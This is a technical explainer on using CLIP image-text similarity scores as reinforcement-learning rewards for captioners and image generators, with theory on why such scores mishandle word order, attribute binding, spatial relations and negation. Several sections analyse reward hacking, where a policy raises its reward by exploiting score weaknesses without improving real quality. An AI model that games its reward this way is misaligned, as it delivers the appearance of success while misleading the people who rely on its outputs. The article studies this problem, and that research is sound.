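# How policies exploit known weaknesses of image-text similarity scores used as rewards

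## How an image-text score becomes a training reward

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a pair of neural networks that turn pictures and texts into vectors (lists of numbers). A picture and a text that match get similar vectors, so comparing the two gives a score for how well the text fits the picture. Researchers use this score to search and classify pictures, to grade captions, and as a reward, meaning a quantity that training pushes a model to increase. The models trained this way write captions for photographs, draw pictures from written prompts, or follow written instructions in a simulated world. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works with rewards, researchers usually call the model in training the *policy*, meaning a rule for producing outputs such as captions, images or actions.

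Image-text similarity scores have known weaknesses. A caption that scrambles the word order, assigns colours to the wrong objects, swaps left and right, miscounts, or drops a "not" can score about as well as the correct caption, and sometimes better. How much harm this does in training depends on how the score is computed and how a training step uses it.

### Contrastive training and the CLIPScore formula

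In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from the internet. They first trained a network to predict each caption word by word, but it learned slowly because people write all kinds of things next to a picture and the exact wording is hard to predict. They then switched to the easier task of predicting which text, as a whole, belongs to which picture.

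Each training step uses a batch of N image-text pairs. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, a text encoder does the same for each text, and the program scales all the vectors to length one. It then computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every text, which is 1 if their vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This gives N × N similarities, N for true pairs and N² − N for wrong ones. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, there are more than a billion wrong pairings per step. For each picture, the program turns the similarities into probabilities over all the texts in the batch, and the loss is high when the picture's own text gets a low probability. It does the same for each text over all the pictures. Training therefore raises the similarity of true pairs relative to wrong ones, which is why the method is called contrastive. The wrong texts are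 the captions of the other pictures in the batch, so nobody writes them specifically to mislead the model.

Before computing the probabilities, CLIP multiplies the cosines by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. At that cap, a text with a cosine of 0.34 gets about 55 times the probability of a text with a cosine of 0.30 (e⁴ ≈ 55). Small differences in cosine can therefore produce large differences in the probabilities used to train CLIP.

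Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a grade for captions. With c for the text vector and v for the image vector, their formula is:

CLIP-S(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The score multiplies the cosine by 2.5, so a caption with a cosine of 0.30 scores 0.75 and one with a cosine of 0.34 scores 0.85. Hessel and colleagues used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, whose cosines ran from roughly zero to 0.4, and the factor makes the scores easier to read by stretching that range to roughly zero to one. Negative values are set to zero as a precaution, though they never observed any. The score is not a percentage or a probability, and it can exceed 1. Other versions of CLIP may spread their cosines differently, so scores from two versions are not directly comparable.

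### Why researchers adopted it as a reward

Older measures of caption quality, such as CIDEr and SPICE, compare a caption with reference captions that people wrote for the same picture. CIDEr counts shared word sequences and gives more weight to rare ones, while SPICE compares the objects, properties and relations that the captions mention. Both need several human captions for every picture and give lower scores to good captions that are worded differently. CLIPScore needs only the picture and the caption being scored.

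The score is also quick to compute, which matters when a training run has to score a very large number of outputs. Hessel and colleagues scored roughly 4,000 picture-caption pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card. In robotics, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, put the time for a CLIP comparison at about 5 milliseconds per video frame, compared with about 2 seconds for methods in which a larger model first describes the frame in words.

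In the original study, CLIPScore also agreed well with human ratings. On Flickr8K-Expert, a collection of 17,000 expert judgements of captions on a scale from 1 to 4, its rank correlation with the ratings (Kendall's τ, times 100) was 51.2, compared with 43.9 for CIDEr and 44.9 for SPICE, even though those two used four or five reference captions. To rule out that CLIP had simply memorised its test pictures, Hessel and colleagues collected 250 private photographs that had never been online and captioned them with two systems. CLIPScore was higher for the caption that most of the three raters preferred in 86% of cases, while the raters agreed with one another in 93%. In another test, it was higher for the true caption than for a copy with one wrong noun phrase ("bicycle" for "motorcycle") 87.2% of the time. CLIPScore did badly on news photographs, where it matched human choices in 65% of cases,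 little better than chance, while the best reference-based measure reached 93%, because news captions name people and occasions that the picture alone cannot confirm.

Hessel and colleagues closed by proposing CLIPScore as a reward for training systems that write literal captions. Their validation only partly supports this use. It tested the score on captions from people and existing captioning systems, and those captions had not been selected for a high CLIPScore. Training a policy on the score does select for high-scoring captions, and agreement with human ratings on ordinary captions does not guarantee agreement on these.

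Plain CLIP similarity is still used in 2026 as one reward among several. *Semantic-First* (2026), a method for generating pictures with a given emotional tone, gives it half the weight in the training signal. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) rewards a text model for descriptions whose CLIP vectors are close to those of the video's frames. *Re³Cap* (2026) lists CLIP rewards for captioning alongside other kinds, such as those based on redrawing the picture from the caption and comparing it with the original, or on checking whether another model can answer questions about the picture from the caption alone.

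### One update of a captioning model

A captioning model chooses words one after another, and a word cannot change by a small amount, so there is no direct way to compute how a slight change of the caption would move the score. Policy-gradient methods get round this. The model samples a caption according to its own probabilities, a scorer grades it, and the update makes that caption more or less probable depending on the grade. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, added a way of deciding what counts as a good grade. For the same picture, the model also produces its greedy caption by taking the most probable word at every position, and the score of the greedy caption serves as the baseline. The direction of the update is then approximately

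(r(sampled) − r(greedy)) × ∇ log p(sampled)

where r is the reward, p the probability that the model gives to the sampled caption, and ∇ log p the change of the model's weights that raises this probability fastest.

Suppose the greedy caption has a cosine of 0.30 and the sampled one 0.34. Their CLIPScores are 0.75 and 0.85, so the difference is +0.10 and the update makes the sampled caption more probable. If the model gave one of the sampled words a probability of 0.2 at its position, the update raises the raw value behind that word by 0.10 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, times the learning rate, and lowers the raw value behind each competing word by 0.10 times that word's probability. If the scores were swapped, the difference would be −0.10 and the sampled caption would become less probable. If the scores were equal, the update would change neither probability. Every word in the sampled caption gets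 the same multiplier, including words that added nothing to the score, so a mistake in an otherwise high-scoring caption also becomes more probable.

The baseline reduces noise in the training without biasing it. The probabilities of all possible captions sum to one, whatever the weights, so subtracting a number that does not depend on the sampled caption leaves the average update unchanged. CLIPScores are almost always positive, so without a baseline almost every update would raise the probability of the sampled caption, good or bad, and only the average over many samples would move the model in the right direction.

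Rennie and colleagues used CIDEr as the reward. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) replaced CIDEr with CLIPScore, which removed the need for reference captions. It also switched to beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial sentences at each step, to generate the caption it compares with the greedy one. A wording can then enter the comparison only if the model already gives it a fairly high probability.

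### Image generators

Most recent image generators are diffusion models or close relatives, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each step as an action in which the policy takes the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image and produces a slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero until the last step, when a scorer grades the finished picture. Each step includes randomness of a known form, so its probability is easy to compute, and the update takes the same form as for a caption, with denoising steps in place of words. The scorer can be any program that returns a number. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used the gradient of the score instead. CLIP is a neural network,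 so one can compute how its score would change with every pixel and carry this gradient back through the denoising steps into the generator's weights. On a score for visual appeal, this was more than 200 times faster than the method of Black and colleagues, but it requires a reward with a usable gradient. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that if the reward comes from a black box, such as a physical simulation, one must first train a differentiable substitute.

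The two routes may also differ in how easily they find a weakness in the score. A policy gradient learns only from pictures the generator has produced. The direct gradient points towards whatever small change would raise the score, whether or not any sample contained it. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, report a hypothesis from earlier work that direct-gradient methods are more open to exploitation for this reason. However, Clark and colleagues did not compare the two routes on this point.

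Many current systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that needs no greedy baseline. Liu, He and Li (2026) describe the method in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and the program normalizes each picture's reward by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the standard version, every denoising step of a picture gets that picture's normalized reward. *Semantic-First* uses groups of twelve. *DanceGRPO* (2025), one of the methods that brought GRPO to image and video generation, uses plain CLIP as one of its rewards.

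As a side effect, the division erases the size of the gaps between scores. Four pictures scored 0.750, 0.751, 0.752 and 0.753 get the same training values as four pictures scored 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. According to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), earlier work on a method called Pref-GRPO attributed reward hacking to this exaggeration of tiny differences.

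### Plain scores, preference scores and other judges

Rewards for matching pictures with texts fall into three groups, and a result obtained with one of them does not automatically hold for another.

*Plain CLIP scores* are the cosine itself and CLIPScore, with the encoders as contrastive training left them.

*CLIP-based preference scores* keep CLIP's two encoders and its comparison of two vectors, but are trained further on human choices. Each training example has a prompt, two pictures made from it, and a record of which picture someone preferred. The program uses the two scores to predict the probability that each picture was preferred, and training brings that prediction closer to the recorded choice. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built PickScore from over half a million choices by users of a web application. It predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy,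 against 60.8% for the CLIP model it started from and 56.8% for guessing. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, fine-tuned CLIP on 798,090 choices, and accuracy on their test set rose from 65.1% to 83.3%.

People choose pictures for their looks as well as for their fit to the prompt, and scores fine-tuned on their choices reflect this. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often gave the higher score to the more attractive picture, sometimes even when it fit the prompt less well. The first version of HPS, in *Human Preference Score* (2023), likewise put more weight on aesthetic quality than CLIP did. When a policy trained on such a score goes wrong, the cause may be the human choices rather than CLIP. The fine-tuning is also unlikely to fix CLIP's handling of grammar, because it compares two pictures under one prompt and never compares a prompt with a scrambled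 version of itself.

*Judges that are not contrastive* include object detectors such as Grounding DINO, which can check whether the things named in the prompt are in the picture. They also include multimodal judges, which are language models that take images as input. The reward can be the probability that such a model answers "yes" when asked whether picture and prompt match. Black and colleagues instead had one, LLaVA, describe the picture and then measured how similar the description was to the prompt. ImageReward is trained on human preferences, like HPS, but belongs here because its network combines picture and text before it produces a score. The LAION aesthetics predictor, another common reward, fits none of the groups. It uses CLIP's image vector but does not take the prompt as input, so it cannot measure a match.

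### Reward hacking, indifference and wrong preference

Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy for a goal in a way that worsens performance on the goal itself. In practice, it is useful to include cases where the reward rises but performance on the goal does not improve. Detecting either kind requires a measure of quality that was not part of the reward.

A score can fail on a property such as word order in two ways, which have different consequences for training. This analysis follows from the update rules above, not from experiments. Suppose a policy describes a photograph of a dog to the left of a bicycle, sometimes writing "left" and sometimes "right".

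If both captions score 0.75, the score does not distinguish between them. When one is the sampled caption and the other the greedy one, the difference is zero and the policy learns nothing about left and right. Every other update changes the same weights, and if one of them makes the policy worse at telling left from right, no reward corrects it. The policy's accuracy on left and right may therefore drift or stay the same. Errors can also become more frequent when they occur alongside something that does raise the score. For example, if captions with "right" tended to mention more objects, and this raised their score, the policy would use "right" more often even though the word itself does not raise the score.

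If the wrong caption scores 0.85 and the correct one 0.75, the score has a *wrong preference*. When the policy samples "right" and its greedy caption contains "left", the update makes the error more probable; in the opposite case, it makes the correct caption less probable. Training reinforces the error only if the policy sometimes samples it, since a policy gradient learns only from sampled captions, and if nothing else in the objective penalises it enough to cancel the gain. A second reward could cancel the gain, as could a penalty for moving away from the original model. Many systems include this penalty, but *Semantic-First* set it to zero in all its reported runs. A test on fixed pairs of captions can therefore reveal a wrong preference, but showing that a policy exploits it requires a training run.

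Accuracy figures often hide whether a reward mostly fails to detect defects or scores them higher. Hong and colleagues compared rewards on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible defects such as distorted objects, and counted a tie as half a point. The detector Grounding DINO reached 0.58 and HPS 0.53. But Grounding DINO gave equal scores to 143 pairs and scored the defective picture higher in only 13, while HPS had no ties and scored the defective picture higher in 94. Some of the HPS margins were very small. For the prompt "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", the clean picture scored 0.3293 and the defective one 0.3362. Such a gap would hardly matter in a self-critical update, but in GRPO it could produce a full-sized update towards the defect if all the pictures in the group scored about this close together.

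## What theory says one similarity number can and cannot express

CLIP's score compares a single vector for the picture with a single vector for the text, and there are two explanations for why it handles grammar badly. One is geometric: no arrangement of vectors could meet all the demands people place on the score. The other is that good arrangements exist, but contrastive training does almost nothing to push the encoders toward them. A geometric limit would apply to every future score of this kind, while better training data could fix a weakness that comes from training.

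### The four conditions

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) used geometry to ask whether any placement of pictures and texts on the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length one, can meet four conditions. They assumed encoders that can place any picture or text anywhere on the sphere, regardless of what CLIP has learned.

In the table, i(x) is the vector of a picture of object x, t(x) is the vector of the text that names x, and the dot means cosine similarity. xᵃ is object x with attribute a, such as a red cube, g is a location or spatial relation, and ¬x means "not x".

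| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Content | A picture scores higher with the name of an object it shows than with the name of an absent one. | i(x)·t(x) > i(x)·t(y); i(x, y)·t(x) > i(x, y)·t(z) |
| 1.2 Content | Two pictures of the same object are more alike than pictures of different objects, even if the attribute or location differs. | i(xᵃ)·i(xᵇ) > i(xᵃ)·i(y); i(x, g₁)·i(x, g₂) > i(x)·i(y) |
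| 2.1 Binding | Changing an object's attribute changes the vector. | i(xᵃ)·i(xᵇ) < 1 |
| 2.2 Binding | A picture of a red object is closer to "red" than a picture of the same object in blue. | i(xᵃ)·t(a) > i(xᵇ)·t(a) |
| 2.3 Binding | Swapping the attributes of two objects changes the vector. | i(xᵃ, yᵇ)·i(xᵇ, yᵃ) < 1 |
| 3.1, 3.2 Space | Changing an object's location, or its relation to another object, changes the vector. | i(x, g₁)·i(x, g₂) < 1; i(x, g₃, y)·i(x, g₄, y) < 1 |
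| 3.3 Space | Pictures that share a location or relation are more alike than pictures that do not. | i(x, g₁, y)·i(x, g₁, z) > i(x, g₁, y)·i(x, g₂, z) |
| 4.1 Negation | No text is less similar to "not x" than "x" itself. | t(x)·t(¬x) < t(y)·t(¬x) |
| 4.2 Negation | A picture of x scores lower with "not x" than with another text. | i(x)·t(¬x) < i(x)·t(y) |
| 4.3 Negation | "Not x" and "not y" are more alike than "x" and "y", because many pictures fit both. | t(x)·t(y) < t(¬x)·t(¬y) |

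According to the abstract, no space can meet any two of the four conditions at once. The proof section argues only that a space meeting Condition 1 cannot also meet Condition 2, 3 or 4. It does not show, for example, that binding and negation exclude each other in a space that ignores content. The proofs therefore support at most the weaker claim, and even that claim needs assumptions beyond the four conditions.

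### Why swapped attributes end in a tie

The argument against binding starts with a lemma about pictures of two objects. It holds that the vector of such a picture must be the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled back to length one. To derive this, Kang and colleagues look for the unit vector u that is as similar as possible to the two objects shown and as dissimilar as possible to the other M − 2 objects. It maximises

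u·i(x₁) + u·i(x₂) − u·i(x₃) − … − u·i(x_M)

This equals u·(2i(x₁) + 2i(x₂) − S), where S is the sum of all M object vectors. If S is about zero, the best u points along i(x₁) + i(x₂).

This derivation assumes more than Condition 1, which only requires the objects in the picture to score higher than the absent ones. Many vectors satisfy that, not just the one that maximises this expression. Kang and colleagues also justify S ≈ 0 by saying random vectors in many dimensions spread out evenly, but that makes their average small, not their sum. The sum of 500 random unit vectors has a length of about √500 ≈ 22, while 2i(x₁) + 2i(x₂) has a length of about 2.8. The sum is exactly zero when the vectors form a regular simplex, with equal angles between all of them, and the supplement uses that arrangement for negation.

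However, the lemma describes the real CLIP fairly accurately. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) estimated a vector for each object, such as a red cube, by averaging CLIP's vectors for all the scenes that contain it. Sums of two such vectors explained 90% of the variance in CLIP's vectors for two-object texts, and 75% to 78% for pictures from three synthetic collections. When they subtracted one object's vector from a scene's vector and added another's, the result retrieved the correctly edited scene in 86% to 100% of cases.

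A picture's similarity to each object in it therefore falls as the number of objects grows. If the objects' vectors are at right angles, a picture of k objects has a cosine of 1/√k with each of them, which is 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight. Kang and colleagues saw the same trend in COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday photographs. Once a photograph held more than six to eight labelled objects, its similarity to their names was about as low as that of random noise images.

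The second lemma brings in attributes, in four steps:

1. By Condition 1.2, a red car must stay close to other cars, so its vector is that of a car plus a small shift: i(xᵃ) = (1 − δ)i(x) + v, where δ is a small number.
2. By Condition 2.2, the shift must bring the picture closer to the word "red". Kang and colleagues assume that it points exactly along that word: v = p·t(a). They call this a strong assumption.
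3. They choose objects and attributes with no special connection, such as a car and a ball in red and black. The number p depends only on δ and on the angle between object and attribute, so "red" shifts the car and the ball by the same vector, p·t(a). Likewise, "black" shifts both by q·t(b).
4. By the first lemma, the picture of a red car and a black ball lies along (1 − δ)(i(x) + i(y)) + p·t(a) + q·t(b). So does the picture of a black car and a red ball, because the order of a sum does not matter. The two pictures get the same vector, which contradicts Condition 2.3.

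When the supplement's simulation adds random noise to the shifts, the two pictures' cosine stays close to 1. A cosine just below 1 technically meets Condition 2.3, but a difference that small may be of little use in practice.

### A worked example, and the assumption behind it

Let **r**, **b**, **c** and **s** be vectors of length one, all at right angles, for red, blue, cube and sphere. If the vector of a scene is the sum of its words, scaled to length one, then

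"red cube and blue sphere" = (r + c + b + s)/2

"blue cube and red sphere" = (b + c + r + s)/2

The two captions have the same vector, so any picture has the same cosine with both, and no picture encoder can fix this. The phrase "red cube", at (r + c)/√2, has a cosine of 0.71 with that vector, and so does "blue cube".

Now give each colour-object pair a direction of its own as well: p₁ for red cube, p₂ for blue sphere, p₃ for blue cube and p₄ for red sphere, all at right angles to one another and to **c** and **s**. Place a red cube at (c + p₁)/√2 and the other three objects likewise. The two scenes become

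"red cube and blue sphere" = (c + s + p₁ + p₂)/2

"blue cube and red sphere" = (c + s + p₃ + p₄)/2

The two pictures' vectors have a cosine of 0.5, so if each caption has the same vector as its picture, the correct caption scores 1 and the swapped one 0.5. The vectors also preserve content. A red cube has a cosine of 0.5 with a blue cube and 0 with a sphere, as Condition 1.2 requires. If the vector for "red" is (p₁ + p₄)/√2, it has a cosine of 0.5 with a red cube and 0 with a blue cube, as Condition 2.2 requires. Conditions 1 and 2 therefore hold, and each scene's vector is still the sum of its objects' vectors, as in the first lemma.

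The assumption v = p·t(a) rules out this arrangement because it makes the shift for "red" the same for every object, whereas here the shift is p₁ for the cube and p₄ for the sphere. The cube's shift splits into a part along "red" and a remainder of equal length, and the sphere's remainder points in the opposite direction. The noise simulation does not cover this case, because the remainder is neither random nor the same for both objects.

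Pairs can outnumber dimensions, because their directions need only be nearly at right angles, and an encoder can compute the directions instead of storing them. This matters because a thousand objects and a hundred attributes make 100,000 pairs, while many versions of CLIP use 512 dimensions. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) gives each object and each attribute a random list of +1s and −1s and multiplies the two lists entry by entry to get the pair's vector. In a simulation with 30 objects, 30 attributes and 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity for the correct caption of a two-object scene was 0.9995 higher than for the swapped caption. These products alone do not reveal which objects are present, so Lo adds a separate term for that, like **c** and **s** above.

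Lo also restated the requirements for content and binding more formally, including that the correct caption must score higher than every wrong one by some margin. Some placement of the vectors meets these requirements whenever scenes hold at most half as many objects as the space has dimensions, or 256 objects for 512 dimensions. Any proof that CLIP-like models cannot bind therefore needs an extra assumption, such as that the text vector depends only on which words occur.

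*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of embedding dimensions restricts which sets of documents a search can return as its top results. This limit concerns how many different combinations of results a collection needs, not whether one picture can score higher with its own caption than with a scrambled copy of that caption.

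### Spatial relations and negation

The supplement's spatial argument uses three pictures of the same two objects. For example, picture 1 shows a cup to the left of a plate, both in the left half of the frame. Picture 2 has the same location but puts the cup to the right of the plate, and picture 3 has the same relation but puts both objects in the right half. Each picture's vector is the common vector for "cup and plate" plus its own shift, e₁, e₂ or e₃. Picture 1 should be more similar to both of the others than to an unrelated arrangement, so e₁·e₂ and e₁·e₃ must both be positive.

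Kang and colleagues then derive each shift from three captions, two about location (t₁ and t₂) and one about the relation (t₃), by adding the captions that fit the picture and subtracting those that do not. e₂ therefore points along t₁ + t₂ − t₃, and e₃ along −t₁ − t₂ + t₃. These shifts are exact opposites, so e₁·e₃ = −e₁·e₂, and the two products cannot both be positive, even if the captions are weighted differently.

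The contradiction comes from the rule for choosing the vectors, as it does with binding. Condition 3 does not require e₂ and e₃ to be opposites. If they lie at 45 degrees on either side of e₁, each has a cosine of 0.71 with e₁ and they are at right angles to each other. A related lemma concerns general words such as "beside". If "left of" and "right of" shift the vector in opposite directions and "beside" lies halfway between them, the shifts cancel for "beside". A picture of a cup above a plate then scores higher with "cup beside plate" than with "cup left of plate", although neither caption fits.

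For negation, the supplement arranges the M object vectors in a regular simplex, so any two have a cosine of −1/(M − 1). The text "not chair" should be close to pictures of everything except chairs, so its best vector is the negative of the chair vector. But then "not chair" and "not penguin" have the same cosine as "chair" and "penguin", which breaks Condition 4.3. "Not chair" is also closer to "penguin" than to "not penguin", although many pictures show neither a chair nor a penguin.

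Adding one dimension removes the contradiction. Let **n** be a direction at right angles to all the objects, and let (n − x)/√2 represent "not x". "Not chair" is still the least similar text to a picture of a chair, but all negated texts now share **n**. With 101 objects, "not chair" and "not penguin" have a cosine of 0.495, while "chair" and "penguin" have a cosine of −0.01. This meets all three parts of Condition 4 for single objects, but it does not show how to handle longer sentences containing "not".

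### What contrastive training rewards

If suitable arrangements exist, we still need to explain why CLIP did not learn one. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) proposed that the reason lies in the training batches. If a batch includes a picture of a horse eating grass, the captions for the other pictures might describe a kitchen, a bus or a birthday cake, so the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to pick out the right caption. Word order would matter only if the batch also contained a caption like "the grass is eating the horse", which random batches almost never do. The encoders can therefore ignore word order and still do almost as well in training.

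Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in captions from two standard retrieval collections and asked CLIP and similar models to match the captions with their pictures. Most models did only slightly worse than with intact captions, and the same was true when the pictures were cut into nine patches and shuffled instead. This shows that the matching task does not require word order, but not that training on the task caused the weakness, which the researchers present as a hypothesis. In earlier work they cite, Tejankar and colleagues came closer to a direct test by training contrastive models on unordered words instead of captions, and the models lost little accuracy in image classification.

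Lo turned the shortcut into a bound. Take any scoring rule that binds attributes correctly, and compare it with a copy that ignores which attribute goes with which object. The copy's training loss is higher by at most

(π + π′) × ln 2, plus a small term,

where π is the chance that the wrong caption is a swapped version of the right one, and π′ the chance that an unrelated wrong caption happens to contain the same words. The small term shrinks quickly as captions with different words become easier to tell apart. If π and π′ together come to one in a million, correct binding lowers the loss by less than 0.000001 beyond that term. For comparison, pure guessing between two captions gives a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The theorem covers a simplified loss with one wrong caption per picture, whereas CLIP used 32,767.

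A second theorem deals with a scoring rule that always binds the wrong way round. Its loss exceeds that of correct binding by only about π times the average margin between right and swapped captions. Contrastive training on ordinary web data therefore hardly distinguishes a score that binds correctly from one that ignores binding or reverses it. A reward that ignores binding scores correct and swapped bindings equally, while one that reverses it scores the swapped binding higher. The training loss gives almost no information about which of these two errors a given model will make.

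This explanation suggests that adding the missing wrong captions to the batch would help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a swapped copy of every caption, and also added pictures that closely resembled those in the batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, did much better on their tests of word order. Lo found that, among the text encoders of 18 released models, NegCLIP's separated swapped captions most widely relative to the ceiling Lo derived for it, though it reached only 35% of that ceiling. NegCLIP differed from some of the other models in its training data and in how much of the model was retrained, so the swapped captions may not be the only cause of its wider separation.

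### Binding within and across the encoders

Even without such training, the encoders may capture more than the score reflects. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP's image and text encoders separately. For each object, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the object's colour from the vector of a scene. Each colour-object pair appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so the probe could not succeed by memorising pairs. On CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders, the probes were right 96% of the time for pictures and 100% for texts, compared with 12% for guessing. Yet CLIP itself did little better than chance at choosing between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped.

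High probe scores need some caution because part of the success, especially with text, does not depend on well-organised binding. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present without connecting them to objects, probes on those encoders still reached 66% for pictures and 85% for texts. A second test gives stronger evidence of binding. A linear classifier on CLIP's picture vectors had to detect whether a picture full of green spheres and red cubes also contained one red sphere, whose colour and shape both occur elsewhere in the scene. It was correct more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while matching pictures with captions stayed at chance.

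The study traces the loss to the comparison between the encoders, which store binding in directions that do not line up. To correct this, Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied every text vector by a single matrix **A** before taking the inner product with the picture vector:

i(picture)·A t(text)

Training only the matrix on captions with swapped attributes, while leaving both encoders unchanged, raised accuracy on unseen CLEVR pairs from 58% to 95%. The cosine between the probe weights for pictures and texts rose from 0.20 to 0.75. Classification of single objects became slightly worse.

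This is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' claim that re-projecting CLIP's vectors, or learning a new score on top of them, cannot help. If swapped scenes had the same vector, no matrix could separate them. As evidence, they fine-tuned CLIP and trained a small network on its paired vectors, and both stayed near chance. But they tested spatial relations, not colours, and one failed training run does not show that a repair is impossible. Their own solution keeps the separate vectors of words and image patches and trains a small network on the grid of similarities between them, instead of comparing just two vectors.

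A vector can also contain information that cosine similarity does not use. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compared ways of reading binding from picture vectors alone. With CLIP, cosine similarity and two methods based on neighbouring vectors scored at or below the 25% expected from guessing. A reward based on plain cosine similarity has the same problem, so binding information that a probe can read does not reach the policy.

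Uselis and colleagues offer a reason for the mismatch between the encoders. In CLIP, the rule that turns "red" and "cube" into a vector for a red cube varies from one combination to the next, so two encoders that learn it separately are unlikely to produce matching vectors for new combinations. When they trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes with enough combinations, the encoders learned a simpler rule that multiplies the representations of properties together, and it worked for objects they had not seen. The encoders could then both recognize single properties and bind them correctly in the same space.

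Some limits could remain even with better training. For vectors built by adding pairs, as in Lo's construction, the margin between correct and swapped captions is about 2/k for k objects, so it falls from 1 for two objects to 0.25 for eight. When descriptions are nested so that every phrase combines two smaller ones, the margin halves with each level, reaching 2/2ᴰ after D levels. In Lo's simulations with 512 dimensions, this margin exceeded the noise threshold only up to two levels. Encoders that combine phrases differently need not follow these formulas.

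### Negation as a region or a direction

Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, argue that no single vector can represent "not a cat", since it would have to match dogs, apples and everything else that is not a cat. Such a vector would need a cosine of at most some β with every cat picture and at least β + δ with every other picture. If m of those other pictures have vectors nearly at right angles to each other, no unit vector can have a cosine much above 1/√m with all of them, so β + δ must shrink towards zero as m grows.

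That is a contradiction only if β is zero or more. The exact opposite of the cat vector has a cosine of −1 with cats and 0 with everything at right angles to them, so it separates the two perfectly. CLIPScore would lose this separation because it sets negative cosines to zero, giving both kinds of picture a score of 0. But real CLIP vectors are concentrated in a small part of the sphere, so the assumption of near-right angles fits CLIP poorly.

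The method in *SpaceVLM* treats a caption such as "a dog but not on grass" as a region that is close to "dog" and far from "grass". A small language model first splits the caption into its wanted and unwanted parts, and CLIP turns each part into a vector, e₁ for the wanted part and e₂ for the unwanted one. If θ is the angle between them and α the angle that counts as close, the middle of the region lies along

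[sin(α + θ/2) e₁ − sin(α − θ/2) e₂] / sin θ

With a cosine of 0.8 between the two parts and a closeness threshold of 0.92, this comes to about 1.10 e₁ − 0.13 e₂, so the method subtracts a little of the unwanted part. It then scores pictures by their cosine with this one vector. This weakens the claim that a single vector cannot represent such a caption, though the vector has to come from something other than CLIP's usual encoding of the full sentence. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues also gave the vector to GALIP, an image generator that takes CLIP's text vector as input. On 107 prompts with a negation, the share of pictures that showed the wanted object and left out the unwanted one rose from 27.3% to 59.7%.

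Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues looked for negation inside CLIP's text encoder (*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). They had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a linear classifier to tell the originals from the negated versions. The classifier used the encoder's intermediate values at the end of each caption. By the fourth layer, its accuracy was at least 99% in three versions of CLIP. The classifier's weights define a direction for negation. For queries with a negation, they replaced 13% of the value at every layer with a vector of the same length in that direction.

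With the shift, a multimodal judge accepted the top picture for 54.3% of 900 simple queries, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", compared with 44.9% for unmodified CLIP. The shift required no retraining of CLIP and did about as well as a version fine-tuned on 12 million examples, which scored slightly higher with two of the three judges. Almost half of the top pictures were still wrong, and the queries were short. The shift is the same whatever the caption excludes. If it were added only to the final text vector, it could not distinguish "no cashier" from "no cart". It can help because later layers combine it with the rest of the sentence.

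Both methods suggest that CLIP's weakness with negation is at least partly repairable. But both change how the text vector is computed, so they don't improve a reward that uses the ordinary vector.

### From a tie to a trained policy

An exact tie between vectors can lead to different training signals, depending on which encoder produces it and whether the policy generates images or captions. Suppose the picture encoder gives the same vector to a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere and to one with the colors swapped, as in the proof by Kang and colleagues, but the text encoder separates the two captions. An image generator then gets the same reward for either picture. A captioning model gets a higher reward for the wrong caption on one of the two pictures, because the same caption scores higher for both.

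If the text encoder instead gives two captions the same vector, a captioning model gets the same reward for either one. An image generator prompted with these captions gets a higher reward for the same one of two pictures under both prompts, even though that picture is wrong for one of them. A theorem about coinciding vectors can therefore imply indifference for one policy and a wrong preference for another.

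Real encoders seldom produce exact ties. In the CLIP version used by the original CLIPScore, Lo measured an average distance of 0.237 (a cosine of about 0.97) between the vectors of two captions with swapped colours. For any picture, the scores of two captions can differ by at most the distance between their vectors, but this limit does not determine which caption scores higher. GRPO rescales the gaps between scores, so which caption scores higher matters even when the difference is tiny.

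The proofs also don't cover the policy, including how often it produces the swapped version. If the policy rarely makes that error and nothing in training favours it, even a permanent weakness may do no damage. A repairable weakness can still do damage if the reward in use has not been repaired.

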